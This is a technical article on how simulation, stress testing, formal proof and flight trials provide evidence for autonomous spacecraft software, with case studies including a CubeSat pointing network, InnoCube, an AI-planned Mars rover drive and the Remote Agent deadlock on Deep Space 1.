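| 6 | Worn | Missed | Normal | Half full |
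| 7 | Weak cell | On time | Stuck | Half full |
| 8 | Weak cell | Late | Normal | Full |
| 9 | Weak cell | Missed | Glare | Empty |

If the planner fails whenever a weak cell and a missed contact occur together, test 9 will expose the failure. If the failure also requires a full memory, the planner will pass all nine tests, because covering every combination of three values takes 27. The guarantee also depends on how engineers define the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of AI systems that answer questions about images. If engineers split "sensor fault" into type and severity, they need fewer tests to cover every pair, but they may never try a severe glare fault with a weak cell.

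Adaptive stress testing uses a second learning system as an adversary. At each step of a simulated run, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as an extra heater load or a late contact. At the end of the run it receives a score:

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + R, if the system fails

score = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − d, if it doesn't

R is a large reward, and d measures how far the run was from failure. The adversary repeats the run many times and learns which disturbances score highest. The d term guides it towards failure, and the logarithms give more probable failures higher scores. For instance, three heater surges, each with a 10% chance, have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so they score higher than a single memory fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

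In the 2018 study, researchers used this method on a prototype of ACAS X, running 2,000 simulations of each of 100 encounters. In 18 of the encounters, they found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an alert, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft.

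The method can also compare software versions. Engineers run the old and new versions in parallel simulators, and the adversary searches for disturbances that make only the new one fail. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the basic method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The method found failures that required less unusual image disturbances than the failures found by simpler searches. Hobbs and colleagues used both combinatorial and adaptive stress testing on their satellite's attitude network, with a simple model of the satellite's motion.

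None of these results is a failure rate. The 18 near collisions don't mean ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters, because the researchers started from dangerous situations and the adversary then searched for ways to make them worse. The situations covered by the nine combinatorial tests don't occur equally often in service either. A search that finds no failures doesn't support the 3/n bound, since the adversary may have missed them.

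### Estimating how often failures happen

With plain random runs, estimating a failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below a given limit. Engineers need roughly 100 failures to estimate a rate to within about 10%. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), that means about a million runs for a rate of 1 in 10,000. For a near-collision rate of one in a billion, Katz and colleagues estimate that billions of simulated encounters are needed.

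Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous conditions more common in the trial, then correcting for this in the result. It uses the same weighting as off-policy evaluation, but here the engineers choose how to collect the data:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × fᵢ

Here xᵢ is the scenario in run i, p is its probability in service, q is its probability in the trial, and fᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

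Suppose a heater fault occurs on 1 orbit in 1,000, and the planner overdraws the battery only when the fault occurs. The engineers simulate 1,000 orbits and include the fault in half of them. If the planner overdraws the battery in 100 of those 500, they give each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is (100 × 0.002)/1,000, or 1 in 5,000 orbits. Random runs would need about 500,000 orbits to produce 100 failures.

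Choosing q is the difficult part. As in off-policy evaluation, the estimate omits failures in any conditions, such as missed contacts, that the data don't include. One remedy is the cross-entropy method, which runs the trial in rounds and shifts q towards the failures found so far. Another, discussed in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), uses a fast approximate model to predict where failures are likely. Failures from a stress test can also help engineers choose q, as long as they run the final estimate on new scenarios.

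The estimate also depends on p. If the heater fault occurs on 1 orbit in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Some systems must be more reliable than testing can show. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before its first failure. Running one copy for that long would take 1.1 million years, and dividing the hours among 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

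They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six corrections. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote, but the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If each version fails on one input in a million, independence would mean that two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. At very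 low failure rates, testing for independence takes as long as testing the whole system. For example, if shared failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

The argument is weaker for slow systems. If software makes one decision a day and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to 1.3 years. Spacecraft planners benefit from this. A planner that makes one decision per 90-minute orbit makes about 29,000 in five years. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in that time is below 1%, engineers need about 8.7 million independent decisions without a failure. At 90 seconds each, that takes about three months on 100 computers. An attitude controller that acts ten times a second has no such advantage. Even for the planner, all 8.7 million decisions would be simulated, so simulator error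 would still limit the conclusion.

### Beyond testing

Butler and Finelli accepted that people would use computers in life-critical systems anyway, and that experiments alone would not be enough to justify this. One alternative is formal proof, which covers every possible case under stated assumptions. For example, Katz and colleagues describe tools that can check whether a neural network always advises a climb when its own aircraft and another are both flying level and the other is below.

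Proof is easiest for small, simple systems. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that proof is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Hobbs and colleagues consider current proof methods for neural networks too limited for complex spacecraft control, because they handle only small problems over short periods. A proof also depends on its assumptions, so one that assumes the battery reading is right doesn't cover a faulty sensor.

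Engineers can also count earlier evidence, such as the record of a previous version. If they judge that record to be worth 27,000 clean runs of the new version, another 3,000 bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. But the earlier evidence would have to be worth about 3 billion clean runs for the same 3,000 to bring the bound down to 1 in a billion. Nearly all the confidence would then come from the engineers' judgement. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest.

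Another option is to accept that the planner will sometimes fail and put a simpler mechanism on the satellite to block its bad commands. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, does this with a runtime shield that enforces nine rules, and adds a program that checks part of the shield's logic by mathematical proof. If the planner makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 decisions and the shield misses one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous command gets through once in a million decisions. As with the three voting programs, this calculation requires the two to fail independently. If both rely on one battery sensor that fails to show a low charge once in 10,000 decisions, the real rate is about 100 times higher.

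## What happened when tested systems went on to real missions?

After a system tested in a simulator flies, engineers can check which faults the simulator trial found, which it missed, and how closely its predictions matched the telemetry. Few missions have published enough data for this comparison. The published flights were demonstrations lasting from a few minutes to a couple of days, so they offer detailed examples but little statistical evidence.

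### A neural network that chose where to point

In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network that chose which way a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox, should face. The satellite's sensor had to point within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and stay at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The assigned direction turned with the orbit, so the angle between it and the Sun gradually shrank.

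The team ran thousands of tests on a simple model with textbook equations of motion, then used a more detailed model of the satellite. They then ran ten processor-in-the-loop tests and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests. The processor tests exposed the two faults mentioned earlier, in how often the network issued new directions and in how it calculated them. Neither fault had appeared in the earlier tests, so more runs on the simple model might never have revealed them. In the hardware tests, the engineers did not simulate broken sensors or wheels, or measure the force that the wheels produced.

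In orbit, the network kept the sensor near the assigned direction until the Sun came close, then turned the sensor away. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor was more than 30 degrees from the assigned direction, so the satellite no longer met its pointing requirement. The network still kept the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

Whether this was a mistake depends on where the Sun was. The satellite can meet both requirements only when the Sun is at least 15 degrees from the assigned direction (45 − 30). If the Sun is 10 degrees away, for example, a sensor that stays 45 degrees from the Sun must be at least 35 degrees from the assigned direction, which is more than the 30 degrees allowed. The network was right to give up pointing and protect the sensor when the Sun was closer than 15 degrees, but at larger angles it gave up pointing that it could have kept. A pass-or-fail score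 for each requirement doesn't distinguish these cases, so engineers should also record whether any direction would have met both.

After the flight, Hobbs and colleagues compared the telemetry with results from the simple simulation, the processor test and the hardware test. The satellite's simulated and real attitudes usually differed by less than 5 degrees. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns. A 5-degree error is harmless if the simulated sensor stays 60 degrees from the Sun, but if the simulated angle is 47 degrees, the real one could be 42, which would break the limit.

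The simple simulation matched the flight well, probably because the network only chose directions and the satellite's existing attitude control system did the turning.

The team ran the simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The comparison is therefore a useful test of whether the simulators compute the right motion from a known start, but it does not show that the team could have forecast the flight, because nobody knew those conditions beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that exact prediction is nearly impossible and that tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the range of performance to expect. Even so, they conclude that ground testing can accurately predict behaviour in orbit, which is a stronger claim than these simulations support.

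A fairer test would check whether the real pointing errors fell within the range predicted by simulation. Engineers could simulate several hundred flights from plausible starting conditions, but they would have to save the range of errors before the real flight so that they couldn't widen it after seeing the telemetry.

### The AFRL announcement

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced on 28 July that a neural network had controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit. The announcement doesn't mention the paper by Hobbs and colleagues, but it almost certainly describes the same flight. Both accounts involve a CubeSat, a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), a watchdog that monitors the network and guardrails that can overrule it, and one of the paper's authors works at AFRL. The network came out of an AFRL research programme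 that *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes as a study of a hypothetical mission, evaluated in simulation.

If AFRL and Hobbs and colleagues are describing the same flight, their two documents are one piece of evidence. Hobbs and colleagues report a missed pointing requirement, but AFRL describes the steering as precise and does not mention the miss.

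The network controlled the satellite during the flight, but AFRL reports that the watchdog and guardrails meant to protect the satellite from it ran in shadow mode. They only recorded how they would have responded.

Hobbs and colleagues report results for the watchdog, BetterNet, a statistical model the team had fitted to simulated data. It uses activity inside the neural network to estimate how likely the satellite is to meet both requirements. In the flight data, this estimate clearly began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. That could be enough time to alert an operator or switch to another controller.

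One correct warning doesn't show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms. If its estimate fell on every orbit, it would have fallen before this miss too. How early the warning comes also depends on how far the estimate must drop to trigger an alarm, and engineers should set that threshold before the flight. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail results for a later paper.

### A controller that drove the wheels

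In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) at the University of Würzburg tested a neural network at the lowest level of control on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. The network set the torque of each reaction wheel once a second, so errors in the simulated wheels could directly affect its behaviour.

The team trained the network entirely in a simulator and varied the conditions so that it would tolerate errors in the model. They changed the satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how strongly it resists rotation, by up to 15% on each axis. They also added sensor noise based on measurements of a test model in a vacuum chamber. After launch, they discovered that InnoCube was more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's magnetic field turned it. They planned to cancel this effect with onboard electromagnets and included errors of up to 25% in that correction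 during the final training.

After uploading the first version of the network, the team limited the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees per second on each axis for safety, and cut the maximum wheel speeds from about 16,400 revolutions per minute to between 500 and 1,000, depending on the wheel. The team had not trained the network under these limits, but on 30 October 2025 it completed its first turn in orbit, taking 114 seconds to settle within 1 degree of the target on every axis. The team then trained it further, under slightly looser wheel limits, before the later tests.

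Those tests exposed several faults that the simulator did not include. After the satellite switched the wheels on, each one took a random time to respond, up to about 20 seconds. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes didn't respond to commands for several seconds. One speed reading jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion didn't change. The team knew before launch that the wheels were unreliable at low speeds. They chose not to correct the wheel model with flight data because they wanted to see whether the network could handle conditions that were not in its training.

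On 17 December, the network made seven turns in a row. The first began from whatever attitude the satellite had, and the other six were the same 120-degree turn. Djebko and colleagues later simulated all seven from the measured starting conditions. The table shows how long the satellite took to settle within 1 degree of its target.

| Turn | Simulated settling time | Settling time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
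| 1 | 14 s | 44 s |
| 2 | 38 s | 92 s |
| 3 | 38 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 36 s | 44 s |
| 5 | 38 s | 96 s |
| 6 | 38 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 36 s | 44 s |

The six identical turns took an average of 37 seconds in the simulator and 69 seconds in orbit. The simulated times varied by only 2 seconds, while the real ones varied by 52. If a planner had allowed 40 seconds for the turn based on these simulations, the camera would have started too early all six times. Doubling the simulated times would not reliably fix this, since two of the turns took more than 90 seconds. In a separate set of six different turns, one was faster in orbit (78 seconds) than in the simulator (96 seconds).

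The network's final accuracy matched the simulator much better. On all 13 turns across both sets, it brought the measured error on every axis below 1 degree and kept it there until the next turn. That consistency is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, which look slightly better because Djebko and colleagues measured final accuracy only from the moment the errors dropped below 1 degree and then stayed there for at least 15 seconds.

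These errors are relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude, which came only from gyroscopes. A gyroscope measures how fast the satellite is rotating, and the software adds up those measurements to estimate which way it faces. If a gyroscope reads slightly too high or low, the estimate drifts, and the controller keeps the estimate on target while the real satellite turns away. The team's training model included typical gyroscope errors of about 0.02 degrees per second on one axis, which would add up to 1.2 degrees in a minute. InnoCube has no star tracker that could have revealed such a drift.

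Djebko and colleagues call their accuracy figures conservative because the telemetry includes noise and some remaining gyroscope error. Random noise does make the measured error look larger, but a constant gyroscope error can hide a real pointing error. The results are good evidence that the network can control the wheels, but weaker evidence that it could keep a camera aimed at a valley.

InnoCube's ordinary controller reached the 1-degree band in only 5 of 13 turns across the same two sets. Djebko and colleagues point out that the comparison wasn't fair, because engineers had tuned that controller by hand for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees and had not adjusted it after launch. The result shows that the network met a stricter target on this satellite, but it doesn't show that a neural network is better than a well-tuned conventional controller.

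Each session lasted at most 15 minutes. A separate monitor could switch the network off if the satellite exceeded its limits, but it never had to. The original design also included a second network that used the electromagnets to slow the wheels down. This function went untested because it takes more than 2,000 seconds, which is longer than a session.

### Who planned the drive on Mars?

The Perseverance drives of December 2025 followed a check on a twin of the rover, but JPL's engineers and the vision-language model that planned the route, Anthropic's Claude, also shaped the result. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude used overhead images to build a route out of ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language,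 a programming language developed for Mars rovers.

The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's twin. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, and that the team verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. Neither reports whether the twin found any problems, which makes the number of variables hard to interpret. Many of them could be temperatures, voltages and software settings that barely change with the route, and checking them would not reveal a hazard missing from the simulated terrain.

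The engineers found at least one problem when they reviewed the route. Images from the ground, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

After the edits, Perseverance completed its drives of 210 and 246 metres. It also had its own navigation system, AutoNav, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. JPL used the rover's data to animate the second drive, showing several possible paths that Perseverance evaluated as it moved.

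| Contributor | Contribution | What the successful drives leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chose the route and wrote the commands | Whether the rover would have completed the original route |
| JPL's twin | Checked the commands and simulated the drive | Whether it would have rejected a dangerous route |
| Human drivers | Used ground-level images and edited the route | Whether their edit prevented an accident |
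| AutoNav | Steered around obstacles between waypoints | How much it corrected the plan |

The drives show that the whole arrangement worked twice, but even a perfect match between the planned and actual routes on JPL's map would not show how much each part contributed. Anthropic reports that only minor changes were necessary, which is encouraging about Claude's planning. However, Anthropic sells the model, and even a minor change could have prevented a serious problem.

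Engineers could separate the contributions with records they may already have. They could run Claude's original route through the twin to see whether it detects the problem at the sand ripples. They could also measure how often and how far AutoNav left the straight line between waypoints. To compare Claude's planning with human planning, they could have drivers plan the same drive from the same images before seeing Claude's route. The twin could then simulate both plans, though it would miss any hazard absent from its terrain.

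The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. The time saved could be worthwhile even if Claude's routes are no better than a human's. To test the estimate, they would have to include the time spent preparing the data and reviewing and correcting the route.

### Commands approved by an onboard simulator

In a test on a NOVI Space satellite, a simulator checked commands on board instead of on the ground. Shield AI (2026), a defence company, announced in August that its Hivemind software had proposed commands and that SAFE, a system from the simulation company Sedaro, had approved them. Sedaro had run SAFE with an onboard simulator on a NOVI satellite in an earlier demonstration.

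Shield AI reports that NOVI's operators verified and validated the operations, but does not say what tests they ran beforehand or what the results were. During a 24-hour experiment, the satellite executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and SAFE had approved. It led a group of six satellites, and the software had to balance imaging, battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health across the group. The other five satellites were virtual, so their part of the trial was still non-actuating.

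The 189 commands show that Hivemind's proposals could pass the onboard check and reach the real satellite, but not how good the check was. The count would be the same whether SAFE refused no other proposals or hundreds of them. Engineers would also need to know whether any refusals were correct. Shield AI gives neither the number of refusals nor the difference between SAFE's predictions and the satellite's later telemetry.

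In a second experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's simulators raised the satellite's success rate in starting contacts over the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points. Shield AI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean nearly twice as many contacts (a rise from 10% to 18%) or the elimination of most failures (a rise from 90% to 98%). It also doesn't give the number of attempts or the conditions in the comparison period, and the orbit could have given the satellite better opportunities for contact during the test.

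### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent, an AI system developed by NASA, controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. It had three main parts. A planner produced sequences of tasks, a program called the Executive turned them into commands, and a third part diagnosed faults and suggested ways to recover.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how engineers tested the Remote Agent by starting with the expected mission and then varying it. They used fast, simple testbeds for many of the variations and more realistic ones for some of the most likely faults. The most realistic testbeds were slow and in heavy demand, so the engineers used them only for the expected mission and some timing and performance tests. Over 18 months, they found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs, most of them with the simple testbeds. They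 then found only minor problems in two dress rehearsals with mission control.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. It completed 70% of its objectives and, according to SpaceDaily, handled a simulated instrument failure. At about 7 a.m. the next day, it was expected to shut down the ion engine but did not. The Executive had stopped issuing commands, although the spacecraft was healthy and the rest of Remote Agent was still running. The engineers collected diagnostic data and halted the experiment that afternoon.

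The Executive had run into a deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for the other. One task was supposed to sleep until it received a signal, but first it checked a counter to see whether a new signal had already arrived. The error happened in four steps:

1. The first task checked the counter, found no new signal and decided to sleep.
2. Before it fell asleep, the second task sent a signal. The counter went up, but the first task had already checked it.
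3. The first task went to sleep and waited for a signal that had already come.
4. The second task waited for a signal from the first, which could send it only after waking up.

The programmers could have prevented this with a critical section, a part of a program that other tasks can't interrupt. If the task does the check and goes to sleep within one critical section, the signal has to arrive either before the check, when the task will notice it, or after the task is asleep, when it will wake the task.

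The deadlock had not appeared in over 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. Nicola Muscettola of NASA's Ames Research Center told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If those runs had been independent and representative of the flight, they would have put the chance of a deadlock below about 0.1% per run. But the order in which tasks run depends on the processor, the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing. If a signal on the testbed always arrives a few milliseconds after the moment when it would cause a deadlock, repeating the test won't produce one, but a slightly different delay in flight can.

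Havelund and colleagues had already found the same kind of error with a different method. In 1997, they analysed part of the Executive with SPIN, a model checker. Such a tool examines every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program, including orders that would be very rare in practice. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Checking the model took another week and revealed five errors. One error let a task miss a signal that arrived after the task checked a counter but before it went to sleep, exactly as happened in the flight.

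The code that failed did not exist until after the 1997 analysis ended, so the engineers could not simply have applied that fix to it. The analysis was also a trial of the method and lacked the resources to cover the whole Executive. Engineers learned from it that a check and a wait belong in one critical section, but a programmer still made the same mistake elsewhere.

After the flight, Havelund and colleagues tested whether model checking could have found this deadlock too. They received the source code on Friday, 21 May, without being told where the error was. One group picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, and another modelled them. By Sunday morning, the checker had found the deadlock. This was a realistic test of the method's speed, but it was easier than a search before launch because the researchers knew that the problem involved communication between the planner and the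 Executive, and they recognised the pattern from 1997.

The ground tests and the model checker found different kinds of faults. Tests on the whole system showed how Remote Agent planned, reacted to failures and worked with the spacecraft. The model checker left out most of that behavior, but it examined sequences of events that the tests might never reach. It could miss errors in code that the researchers hadn't modeled.

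The Deep Space 1 team found the cause of the deadlock on the day it happened and wrote a patch, but decided not to send it because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. On Friday they ran the unpatched version for another six hours, and it completed the remaining 30% of the objectives. A score based only on objectives would give Remote Agent 100%, even though it had stopped commanding the spacecraft after about 20 hours.

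Because Remote Agent was an experiment, NASA did not hold it to the testing standards for ordinary flight software. Instead, its engineers made sure that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could switch off the entire experiment.

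## What does flight qualification require beyond these trials?

A planner that schedules a satellite's work every day doesn't get the exemption from ordinary testing standards that NASA gave Remote Agent. Its operators need evidence about heat, vibration, radiation and real hardware, as well as about its decisions.

### Four separate decisions

According to the NASA definition that Hobbs and colleagues cited in 2022, engineers qualify a design once, however many units they build, as long as the design stays the same. Some qualification tests take place at the extremes of the expected environment. An authority then audits the evidence and certifies the design for flight.

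Acceptance testing checks an individual built unit. Suppose an operator orders three satellites of the same qualified design, and a technician swaps two wires on the third, so one reaction wheel spins the wrong way. The design is still sound, but only a test of the third satellite will reveal the fault.

The operators make the other two decisions about commands, which are whether to approve a single plan, such as the imaging pass over the flooded valley, and whether to let the planner schedule passes without asking. JPL's engineers edited and approved two of Claude's routes on Mars, but that did not give Claude standing permission to drive the rover.

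| Decision | What it covers | What a simulator trial contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify the design | Every unit built to that design | Evidence that the software meets its requirements in simulated conditions | Flight hardware at the extremes of its environment |
| Accept a unit | One satellite | Predicted results to compare with the satellite's test results | Faults in that satellite's parts and wiring |
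| Approve a plan | One set of commands, for a limited time | A forecast of the plan's effects | Whether the satellite will be in the expected state and carry out the commands |
| Permit autonomous operation | A class of decisions, within limits | A record of good and bad proposals in many situations | How the system behaves with real authority, and whether people can take it back |

### Test or analysis?

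The European standard for verification, ECSS-E-ST-10-02, recognises four methods: test, analysis, review of design and inspection. In a test, engineers measure what a product does in a representative environment. Analysis includes calculation and computer simulation.

One simulator run can be both a test of the planner and an analysis of the satellite. Running the planner's real code in the simulator tests the requirement that it never propose a recording longer than 255 seconds. The same run provides only analysis for the requirement that the battery stay above 60% charge, because the simulator represents the battery with equations. Classifying the whole run as a test overstates the strength of the evidence about the battery.

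A companion standard, ECSS-E-ST-10-03, covers the testing of hardware. It separates qualification tests, which go beyond the expected conditions, from the milder acceptance tests for each flight unit. For example, if engineers expect a flight computer to reach 40°C in orbit and use margins of five degrees, they might accept each unit at 45°C and qualify the design at 50°C. Running the planner in a simulator, however many times, provides no evidence that the flight computer will work at these temperatures. Projects that can't afford a separate qualification unit can put the flight unit through a combined "protoflight" campaign.

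NASA's main software rules, in NPR 7150.2, vary by class of software and are strictest for spacecraft that carry people. Project managers must trace requirements to tests and tests back to requirements, so that reviewers can find untested requirements and functions that nobody asked for. They must also put software under version control before testing it and plan which tests to repeat after a change.

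The rules on uploads matter particularly for neural networks. Project managers must have acceptance tests for any uploaded data, rules or code that affects how the software behaves. New network weights are data, and they could make a satellite behave quite differently even if the program that reads them stays the same. The Würzburg team retrained InnoCube's network between its first turn in orbit and the later tests. In an operational mission under these rules, uploading the retrained network would require its own tests.

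Under the NPR, engineers can validate software on either the target platform or a high-fidelity simulation, so a simulator trial can sometimes formally satisfy this requirement. NASA's software engineering handbook advises engineers to eventually validate on the real platform where possible. It cites the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter after a mix-up between metric and imperial units that it attributes partly to unverified integration between the software and the mission's other systems. Engineers who use a simulator to qualify flight software must also show that the simulator is fit for that purpose, using the kind of evidence specified in NASA-STD-7009.

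The current edition, NPR 7150.2D, does not apply retroactively to software activities that began before it took effect, such as those for the Hubble telescope. A team that wants to add a planner to an old satellite therefore has to find out which rules apply to the new software and which apply to the software around it.

NASA-STD-8739.8, the standard for software assurance and safety, adds checks by people other than the developers. On projects that need full independent verification, these reviewers choose their own methods, report to different managers and control their own budget. Reviewers who rely on the developers' simulator can still be misled by its errors.

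Requirements are harder to trace in systems that use machine learning. An engineer can usually point to the lines of ordinary code that enforce a minimum battery level, but a trained network has no such lines. Engineers must instead trace the requirement to training data, test scenarios, measured results and any separate mechanism that enforces the minimum. ECSS's 2024 machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02, offers guidance but, like other ECSS handbooks, sets no binding requirements.

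In *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, Casasco (2026) says that machine learning in mission-critical systems is hard to explain and verify. Casasco, who heads the ESA section responsible for the architecture of guidance, navigation and control systems, expects the breakthroughs to come in cars and civil aviation, and space to follow. For now, he recommends combining machine learning with existing methods and using it only where it adds something.

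### Claims and evidence

The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), a guide to developmental testing, warns that the performance of black-box software is unknown in untested scenarios. Among other practices, it recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. An assurance case for a satellite planner might contain the following claims.

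| Claim | Software-only trial | Processor test adds | Hardware test adds | Flight adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its decisions are good | Most of the evidence, from thousands of scenarios | Decisions made by the flight version | Decisions based on real sensor readings | Situations nobody simulated |
| It decides in time | A rough estimate | Measured computing times on the flight processor | Delays in control boards and sensors | Delays under the mission's real workload |
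| Its interfaces work | Message formats and units | Exchanges with the flight software | Electrical connections and signs | The real radio link and control room |
| Actuators respond as expected | Nothing beyond the model | Nothing beyond the model | Measured response on a bench | Response in orbit, including wear |
| It tolerates radiation | Effects of simulated memory errors | Effects of errors inserted into real memory | Little, unless engineers irradiate the parts | The mission's actual exposure |
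| It survives vibration and temperature | Nothing | Nothing, on an ordinary bench | Evidence only if the test includes a shaker or thermal chamber | Launch and the orbit's real temperatures |
| It recovers from faults | Many faults and combinations | Restarts and overloads of the processor | Failed or disconnected devices | The few faults that happen to occur |
| Operators can take over | Rehearsed procedures | Shutdown of the software on its real processor | Shutdown while real devices are running | Takeover across real delays and gaps in contact |

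Evidence doesn't always improve from left to right along a row. A flight may produce no faults, and nobody would deliberately break a wheel and a star tracker in orbit to test the planner. Software-only trials are the best place to try rare combinations of faults, but they provide no evidence about vibration, however many are run.

The usual name for a test may not show what the test left out. "Hardware-in-the-loop" can mean a bench with one control board or a bench with every sensor and wheel. The rig that Hobbs and colleagues used in 2026 had no simulated faults or force measurements, so its results are weak evidence for two of the claims in the table.

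Hobbs and colleagues also describe robotic emulation, a kind of test between the hardware bench and flight. Robot arms, drones or low-friction tables physically reproduce a satellite's movements, often at a reduced scale. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a one-centimetre error by a robot arm becomes a ten-metre error that the software must handle. This is a hard test of cameras and navigation. They skipped it for their pointing network, mainly because they weren't testing sensing or perception.

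### Starliner's short test

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. The capsule set its mission clock by reading the time from its Atlas V rocket at the wrong point before launch, so the clock was off by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, Starliner behaved as if it were in a different phase of the mission. It missed the engine burn that should have put it into orbit and wasted propellant by holding its orientation too precisely.

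Controllers tried to step in, but an intermittent radio link delayed their commands. By the time they got the capsule into a stable orbit, it had too little propellant left to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched the software for other mistakes and found one in the sequence for discarding the service module, the section with the main engines. The software would have sent the wrong instructions to the module's thrusters, which could have pushed the module back into the capsule after separation. They uploaded a correction before landing.

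Boeing had tested the mission in segments. Its joint test with the rocket's software stopped when the capsule separated, before the first burn. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said in early 2020 that running this test through the burn would have exposed the clock error. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours.

The thruster error went undetected for a different reason. Boeing had tested the disposal sequence with an emulator, a software imitation of the service module's propulsion controller, because the real hardware was in use for an engine test. The emulator contained the wrong configuration, so the faulty software appeared to work.

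NASA and Boeing's joint review concluded that the company could have detected both errors before launch. The reviewers made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. These included a full end-to-end test before each flight, using as much flight hardware as possible, and a search for gaps in the simulators and emulators. The reviewers also asked Boeing to check its tests of every software requirement that has several logical conditions, because the clock was meant to take its time from the rocket only under particular conditions.

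More runs of the same segments would not have helped, because the error lies in how the capsule gets the time. A test of the orbital phase that starts with the correct time will pass however often engineers repeat it. A trial of the imaging planner would miss the same kind of error if every rollout began with a correct clock and a freshly loaded schedule. At least some runs should begin with the satellite switched off and include startup, contact, the pass and the recharge afterwards, without engineers correcting any values during the run.

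### Readiness levels

Agencies often rate a technology's maturity by technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9 that grew out of NASA's work in the 1970s. At level 4, basic components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 7, in an operational one. At level 8, the finished system has passed qualification, and at level 9, it has been proven in successful missions.

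The scale worked well for Terrain Relative Navigation, which compares camera images with a map to guide a landing on Mars. Hobbs and colleagues recount that engineers first tested the algorithms on recorded images, including some from a sounding rocket. They moved to prototype computers, then to helicopter flights over varied ground, then to a rocket that took off and landed vertically. In 2021 the system guided Perseverance to within five metres of its target. Its task was narrow, and engineers could check its output against a known position at every stage.

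Planners are harder to place on the scale, and Hobbs and colleagues give three reasons. Engineers can track the size, weight and power of a new battery as it matures, but they have to judge autonomy by its decisions in circumstances that nobody can fully list. The levels also assume a human controller whose judgement is taken for granted, so they don't measure whether people should trust the system that replaces that controller. Finally, the later levels require a realistic environment, which is hard to provide for a space system.

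A single technology readiness level can also obscure a serious fault. Remote Agent met the definition of level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, even though it stopped commanding its spacecraft partway through the demonstration.

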